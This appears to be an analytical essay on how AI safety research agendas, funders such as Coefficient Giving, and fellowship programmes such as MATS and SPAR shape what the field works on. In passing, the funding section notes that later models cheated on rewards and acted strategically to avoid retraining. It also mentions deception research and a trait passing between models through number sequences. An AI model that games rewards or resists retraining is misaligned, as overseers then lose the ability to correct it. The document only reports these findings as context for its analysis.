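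Open Philanthropy's early review covers what the problem is, what a philanthropist could do about it and who else is working on it, which roughly correspond to the three factors. It also includes an example of the factors conflicting. Dario Amodei, then an adviser, suggested that AI's effect on military strategy, including nuclear deterrence, might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, but also one of the hardest to address. That risk would score high on importance and neglectedness and low on tractability. Because the factors are multiplied, its total score could be excellent or close to zero, depending on how low its tractability is.

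Neglectedness also depends on where the funder draws a category's boundary. If a research area receives $20 million a year, a $1 million donation adds 5%. If the funder instead counts only a sub-area that receives $1 million, the same donation adds 100%. The sub-area looks twenty times as neglected, although the donation would pay for the same work by the same researchers.

The historical figures Critch presented show the same effect. In 2014, another $1 million would have increased spending on technical research by 105% but the total including related efforts by only 38%, and a donor could have defended using either number.

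In principle, the other factors should cancel this effect. Suppose solving the whole area's problem is worth 1,000 units, solving the sub-area's part is worth a twentieth of that, and every 10% increase in resources solves 1% of either. The last column of the table shows what happens if a funder uses the sub-area's budget but the whole area's importance.

| | Whole area | Sub-area, scored consistently | Sub-area, with the whole area's importance |
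|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $20 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Increase from another $1 million | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Value of a full solution | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Value of the donation | 5 | 5 | 100 |

The first two calculations agree, so a narrow category does no harm if the funder lowers its estimate of the category's importance to match. Funders can easily forget this in AI safety, because people justify nearly every topic by citing the same enormous danger. An applicant who studies one small method can truthfully say that superintelligence might kill everyone and that hardly anybody else studies this method. The second statement is true of almost any project described narrowly enough.

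Narrow categories can still be useful. If the sub-area were worth 200 units instead of 50, the donation would be worth 20, and a funder who looked only at the whole area would miss a good opportunity. Splitting a field helps only if the funder then judges separately how much each part matters. The 2025 call divided model transparency into seven areas, including benchmarks for interpretability and small "toy" models for studying it. Either could look neglected while interpretability as a whole looked crowded.

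A large grant can also make a neglectedness score out of date. If an area receives $160 million, another $1 million increases its funding by only about 0.6%, so a donor relying on last year's estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### What happens if safety research is a single category?

Some economists don't divide safety research into sub-areas. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a laboratory that divides its computing power among research on capabilities (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. In his reference case the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was a commitment about s, the safety share.

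Capability research advances at a pace of φ(F)(xK)^ε, where K is the total computing power, x is the share of it used for capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the current model has capability F. With ε at ½, halving x cuts the pace to about 71% of its previous level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later moment.

Gan asked whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the schedule for new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but people are exposed to existing models for longer and customers wait longer for the best ones. The better choice depends largely on the share of computing power customers would get once the laboratory had finished its capability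 research. In the baseline case, it is better to take it from customers if that share is above 63.5%.

In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taking computing power from customers and using much of it early lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The policy removes about half the danger accumulated over the whole period in both cases. If H is that accumulated danger, the chance of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), and H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Gan describes these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real danger.

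The single stock is a reasonable simplification for deciding who should pay, but it leaves out which research to fund, the choice that agendas are meant to inform. In the model, a chip used to make image classifiers harder to fool can count for as much as a chip used to detect deception. The topics may also depend on one another. Suppose developers need both a way to train a model well and a reliable test of whether the training worked. Ten units of the first and none of the second add up to the same stock as five of each, but developers without the test would not know whether their model was safe.

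Some kinds of research also take longer than others to become useful. Critch guessed that the 2016 list of concrete problems would have an impact in about five years, MIRI's agenda for advanced machine learning in ten, and agent foundations in fifteen. Gan's dangerous period lasts only 18 months at full speed. A topic that needs fifteen years would contribute nothing during those 18 months unless AI sped up the research, even though it would count toward the stock.

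The advice to spend early depends on early discoveries still applying to later models. If they do, they protect people for longer. But Pachocki has reported that reading models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, so some safety knowledge evidently becomes less useful over time. A laboratory facing that problem might do better to save computing power for methods it could test on stronger models.

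To enforce a minimum share for safety research, a regulator would also have to define what counts as safety research. Gan recognises that it is hard to tell apart from capability research, and he modelled cases in which safety work also advances capabilities. A company with a quota to meet would have a strong incentive to classify such work as safety.

### Do agendas follow people and new models?

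Resolution is the best case for thinking that agendas follow other things. Researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment, founded Resolution in June 2026. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million, with $52 million more if hiring goes well and the organisation needs the computing power. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

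The grant is four times the planned budget of the entire 2025 call, in which individual grants would typically be no larger than $5 million. Resolution wants to develop alignment methods that deserve high confidence, combining theory with rigorous experiments. Only two areas on the 2025 list, one of them starred, came under "trust from first principles", and the list set a high bar for new ways of aligning superintelligence. It gave little sign that the funder's largest technical grant would go to this kind of work about a year later.

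New models were part of the reason. Resolution argued that AI systems had become able to make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to check an answer than experimenters who try to raise a score. It said that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". If that is right, money for theory buys much more in 2026 than it did in 2016, when Open Philanthropy hesitated over MIRI's agenda, at least on questions that are already well stated.

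These are the recipient's reasons, and the funder may have had others. Resolution also argued that safety donors were becoming able to compete with AI companies for researchers and computing power. It plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic salaries and wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A university group would struggle to spend $160 million on theory, but an organisation that buys large amounts of AI reasoning might be able to.

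The founders' track records probably mattered too, because a funder that has watched people work for several years can judge them more easily than it can judge their theory. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK institute. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post to work on singular learning theory at Timaeus, and Open Philanthropy had already recommended $1,557,000 in grants to Timaeus.

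Coefficient Giving's general approach has also changed as AI has developed. Berger and Oehlsen, the funder's leaders, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that they saw few obvious ways to help when the funder started this work in 2015, so it supported academics and new institutions and let them choose their methods. Later models behaved in ways that safety researchers had long predicted, such as cheating on rewards and acting strategically to avoid retraining, which gave researchers real examples to study. Several of the 21 topics in the 2025 call concern such behaviour. Nobody could have proposed them as experiments on language models in 2015, because no suitable models existed.

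Agendas still matter. Researchers had written about deception for years before they could test it, and those arguments probably helped funders see why an odd result in a language model mattered. It seems likely that funders get ideas from agendas and act on them when new models appear.

Some grantmakers start with their own view of what work is missing, then look for people to do it. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this active grantmaking. The funder writes a proposal for a new organisation, then pitches it to possible founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders, offers "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". In such cases, the funder's own agenda decides where the money goes.

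A shortage of staff can affect where the money goes more than any agenda does. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had struggled to hire enough technical grantmakers, which held it back. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money in the field might take years to spend for the same reason. One participant, whose view appears in the comments on *Survey of AI safety*, a 2026 survey of people in the field, thought the main constraint was talent, not money.

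A funder with few evaluators has reason to prefer topics the evaluators already know, because those applications take less time to assess. The bias admitted in the 2025 list may therefore have been sensible for the funder, even though it was bad for unfamiliar ideas. Such a bias also favours modest projects with predictable results. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious research. Resolution's grant, two months later, suggests that ambitious projects can get funding if their founders are well known. One commenter who replied to Braun doubted that ambition was always good, because they thought attempts to understand neural networks completely had probably taken talented people away from more useful work.

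### When most of the money has a few sources

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety and Resolution's only funder so far. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that it also gave $36 million to Redwood Research. Its judgement of which categories matter can therefore affect much of the field. If there were instead twenty equal funders, each with its own list of categories, a badly drawn category in one list would misdirect about 5% of the money.

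*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a forum post, argues that clever people in separate organisations are more likely to hedge against one another's mistakes than the same people in one office. It adds that a dominant funder's collapse would hurt everyone, as the FTX Foundation's did. Berger and Oehlsen's partial answer is that they deliberately support people who disagree with them. They funded one group that found language models could help untrained people make new pathogens, and another that found the models added little risk of a biological attack. They also gave first prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their views. Supporting dissenters makes it less likely that one opinion will dominate, but the same people still choose which dissenters to fund.

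Having several donors gives only partial protection if those donors share people and priorities. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the research group's backers. FAR.AI also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Schmidt Sciences helped to finance. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation overlap in many areas, including resilience to AI, and that the foundation had hired one of his colleagues. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience one of its four areas in the same year. It gave reasons other than funding, and the timing alone can't show whether funding influenced the category or the reverse.

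The next big increase in funding depends on the AI companies. According to Stan, Berger expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Donors whose fortunes consist of AI shares would lose money if governments halted AI development, so they have a financial reason to prefer technical research to campaigns for a slowdown. They may not have acted on it, and the co-founders' pledges suggest that keeping their wealth isn't their main aim. It is still worth checking whether the work these donors support includes proposals that would lower the value of their shares.

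Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how badly a fall in the value of AI companies would hurt safety funding. He wrote his questions in October for a strategy summit and published them in November with comments from about five people. His first question was how likely the leading laboratories are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Anthropic's Claude had put the chance at 10%. Chen suspected that established donors, laboratory employees and the OpenAI Foundation all had much of their wealth tied to AI. If donors' giving also fell by 80%, a budget of $100 million would shrink to $20 million.

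Another comment was that safety funding might be much less useful after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That would be true if the crash slowed every developer, and Chen thought China would probably stall too. But he also mentioned a case in which a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. Donors who had relied on Anthropic shares would then have little to give, while another developer kept building more powerful systems.

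## Do agendas decide what new researchers work on?

Agendas probably influence what new researchers work on, but mostly through the people who supervise them. Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship, a programme of around three months in which an experienced researcher, called a mentor, supervises a newcomer's project. Applicants choose among the topics mentors offer, and the organisers choose the mentors. A topic that no mentor wants to supervise will get few newcomers, even if it ranks highly in an agenda.

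### How a category becomes a position

One of the best-known programmes is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which runs in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, applicants first choose tracks, which are broad research areas. Those who get through then apply to streams within the tracks. Each stream has one or more mentors and is "organized around a research agenda". MATS compares this second stage to applying to PhD supervisors.

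MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams in seven tracks for Winter 2027. The numbers below add up to 74 because 17 streams belong to more than one track.

| Track | Streams | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | Experiments on AI control, interpretability and scalable oversight |
| Policy and governance | 11 | Regulation and the technology to enforce it |
| Biosecurity | 9 | Detecting dangerous pathogens |
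| Founding and field-building | 6 | Starting new organisations |
| Theory | 6 | The mathematics and philosophy of agency and alignment |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | How soon and how suddenly AI will advance |
| Systems security | 4 | Protecting models from theft |

All three of Dewey's areas are represented here, but most of the streams are in system design. Forecasting, the closest match to his technical foresight, shares a track of four streams with other topics. The theory track is also smaller than it looks, because four of its six streams are in the empirical track too.

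SPAR, a part-time remote programme, uses much finer categories. It offered 137 projects in spring 2026, each with a named mentor and one or more topic labels, such as "compute governance" or "AI welfare". Among the first 50 on its list, 11 are labelled "alignment", 11 "international governance", 10 "AI security", five "mechanistic interpretability" and one "scalable oversight". The first 50 aren't a random sample, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the whole list.

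The number of projects in a category can depend heavily on a few people. Seven mentors offered the 11 projects on international governance, and one of them, Aaron Scher of MIRI, offered three. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute offered two more, as well as three of the five biosecurity projects. If neither had mentored that spring, there would have been six projects on international governance and two on biosecurity. An observer might then have concluded that the field had lost interest in both subjects.

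Scher's projects are also a clear example of an agenda turning into positions. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and he offered projects on monitoring chip production during a halt, limiting the connections between groups of chips, and checking whether existing chips are secure enough to use in verifying an agreement. But Scher works for MIRI, which wrote the agenda, so the list doesn't show whether the projects came from the agenda or from his own interests.

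Programmes differ in how much freedom they give newcomers to choose their projects. At AI Safety Camp, teams work on projects the organisers have already selected. In one large group of MATS streams, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, mentors pitch projects, fellows can pitch their own, and the programme matches people by preference. Fellows at GovAI, a governance research centre, choose their own projects, according to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). A published agenda could influence GovAI fellows more directly, because they have no list of projects to pick from.

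Competition for places also affects the choice. In the blog post *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) put the MATS acceptance rate at roughly 5–8% and reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application, 13 of them on material for particular streams. Such low odds give applicants good reason to choose the streams most likely to accept them, even if another topic seems more important.

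### Counting projects and following people

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg (2026) tried to find where the field was "betting on training the next line of researchers". Garg collected projects and streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the London programme Pivotal, and labelled each with research themes. These listings are a better guide to what newcomers can do than a list of priorities, because somebody has agreed to supervise each project.

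However, the public lists show which projects are offered, not how many people work on them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda takes about eight fellows in one MATS stream. If eight governance mentors each offered a project for one person, counting listings would make governance look eight times as large as Nanda's stream, although both would train about the same number of people.

A separate dataset covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes who mentioned their fellowships on LinkedIn. Only 21.5% had done another fellowship. 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% had done one after, including a few who had done both. Most people therefore had just one fellowship in which to try out a topic, which makes the options available that season more important.

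Those who did move tended to stay within either technical or governance work. MATS shared the most people with SPAR (13), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA, a technical training course (7). GovAI shared the most with ERA (13), IAPS (9) and Talos (7), which all train people for governance work. This may only mean that engineers and lawyers have different skills. The dataset doesn't record what anyone studied, so it can't show whether people changed topics within technical or governance work.

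About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, though the compiler judged this quickly and without a formal definition. The true figure may be lower, because people who leave the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship. The dataset includes 218 people from MATS, which claims 446 alumni.

### Direct evidence of influence

One of MATS's leaders remarked that the 2023 Shallow Review would help with planning the next programme. This is direct evidence that an organiser found the survey useful, but it doesn't show that anyone chose a different mentor because of it. The best-documented change at MATS around that time was the addition of governance mentors, which probably had another cause, since the Shallow Review covers technical research. In a retrospective, MATS announced plans to support governance mentors and to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance",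 and its summer 2024 programme had at least four governance mentors.

Organisers have a lot of influence over what new researchers work on because they choose the mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS and 57 mentors took part. If all 57 came from those applications, MATS turned down about half of the applicants. An agenda that affected those decisions could change what dozens of fellows worked on, even if none of the fellows read it.

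The strongest evidence that a particular document influences what new researchers work on comes from Anthropic's fellowship, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Fellows work on questions that the company considers a priority, and it refers applicants to its "tasting menu" of recommended research for a fuller list of its interests, so they have an obvious reason to read it. Fellows can still produce results that nobody could have listed in advance. In one project, they found that a preference for owls could pass from one model to another through sequences of numbers, as long as both started from the same base model.

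There is also good evidence that individual mentors matter. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)* that five of his eight fellows in an earlier programme had done very little interpretability before. They chose to apply to him, so they presumably had some interest in the subject, but they became interpretability researchers under him, at least for a few months.

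Some fellows go on to supervise others. Two of Nanda's former fellows, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, have since run MATS streams of their own. The MATS page *Arthur Conmy* lists interpretability of reasoning models first among his topics. A research area can grow this way for years without anyone consulting an agenda, but only if it has mentors to begin with.

### Do jobs and grants discourage ambition?

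A 12-week programme suits projects that produce a result in that time. Fellows also need something to show employers, and MATS advertises that work in its large group of streams usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow who spent the programme on a problem that might take ten years could finish with nothing to publish.

This is part of a wider argument about incentives. In May 2026, Braun began an exchange with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and others by praising people who had taken risks on ambitious research that hadn't worked out. He meant people who give up money and recognition for research they think is valuable, and an overlapping group who try to solve fundamental problems whose solutions would greatly improve our ability to control AI. His examples of worthwhile ambitious work included agent foundations and the mathematical theory of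 deep learning.

One critic agreed with Braun that jobs at AI companies discourage such research, because the companies push staff towards their current priorities. But the critic disagreed about grants, pointing out that Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI and was another of Braun's examples, had funding. Braun replied that Byrnes could probably earn more than ten times as much by joining a company and doing less ambitious safety work. Both could be right, since a grant can make ambitious research possible even if the researcher could earn far more at a company.

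A commenter from Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for researchers using mathematical methods to get stronger assurances of safety. That was more than Coefficient Giving spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The commenter didn't think the figure settled the matter, but it shows that funders weren't ignoring ambitious work.

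A shortage of people who can judge proposals may be a bigger obstacle than money. Another participant thought that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate many ambitious proposals, and that they tended to have strong opinions and favourite projects. The same shortage would affect training, because a newcomer with an unusual idea needs a mentor who can tell whether it is any good. MATS had tried, with mixed results, to teach "research taste", the ability to judge which problems and approaches are promising. One commenter blamed the mixed results on the lack of a good way to measure whether taste had improved.

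One commenter replied that the typical AI safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and so shouldn't be much more ambitious. Braun largely accepted this, and encouraged new researchers to take on narrow projects provided they knew why they were doing so. This seems right for a first project, since a quick result shows beginners what they got wrong. But as another commenter noted, favouring narrow problems can distort the field's view of what is important. For example, a hundred small practice studies of one method could make that method look like a priority in the next survey.

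### A community that recruits and does research

Agendas may have more effect earlier, when people decide whether to enter the field. In the *First Monday* article *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models. They argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that its recruitment and research reinforce each other.

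Ahmed and colleagues looked at four kinds of activity: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. If they are right, the same network may persuade people that the problem is urgent, train them to study it, and judge the results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related worry, that researchers concerned about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual community but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

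The study usefully describes how people enter the field, but it is weaker at explaining what they work on once they arrive. The imaginary student could end up in any of MATS's seven tracks. Ahmed and colleagues also treat the overlapping groups as one coherent community, although its members disagree about basic questions. Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's main agenda would help, and people who read the same forums disagree about whether careful companies should stop immediately.

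Physics and medicine also have student societies, career advisers and prizes, so finding these in AI safety doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong. A comparison with another young field would show whether AI safety is unusual. One forum reader objected that the abstract and introduction made it hard to find the main point.

Notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency* give a stronger version of Ahmed's view, in which the community perpetuates its own sense of urgency, much of which stems from American hostility to China. Fear of China probably drives some of the race to build AI, but it explains much of the safety research poorly, since several SPAR projects study how countries that distrust each other could agree to limits.

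### Data that would separate agendas from mentors

Two recent changes of direction look like natural experiments. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

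Someone could compare the projects these teams' mentors offered before and after each announcement with those offered by interpretability mentors elsewhere. Suppose the share of reverse-engineering projects fell from 80% to 30% among the teams' mentors and from 80% to 60% among the others. The teams' change of direction might then account for 30 percentage points of the 50-point drop, and the rest would reflect a trend across the field.

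Even this wouldn't isolate the effect of a published agenda. Nanda and Engels are mentors who also wrote the announcement, and both teams had been changing direction for about a year before they published. A better test would compare what the same mentors proposed before and after the release of an agenda they didn't write, such as Coefficient Giving's 2025 list of 21 topics. It would also need to include the proposals that programmes rejected, because otherwise a change in the organisers' taste could look like a change in the mentors' interests.

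Programmes could ask applicants which topic they want to study before showing them any projects, then record what they applied for, what they worked on and what they were doing two years later. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show whether the fellowship changed what fellows worked on or whether they would have chosen the same topics anyway.

A programme could also run an experiment at almost no cost by showing a published agenda to a random half of its applicants before they choose a topic. With 1,000 people in each half, if 10% of those who didn't see the agenda and 13% of those who did applied to work on one of its neglected topics, the difference would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.
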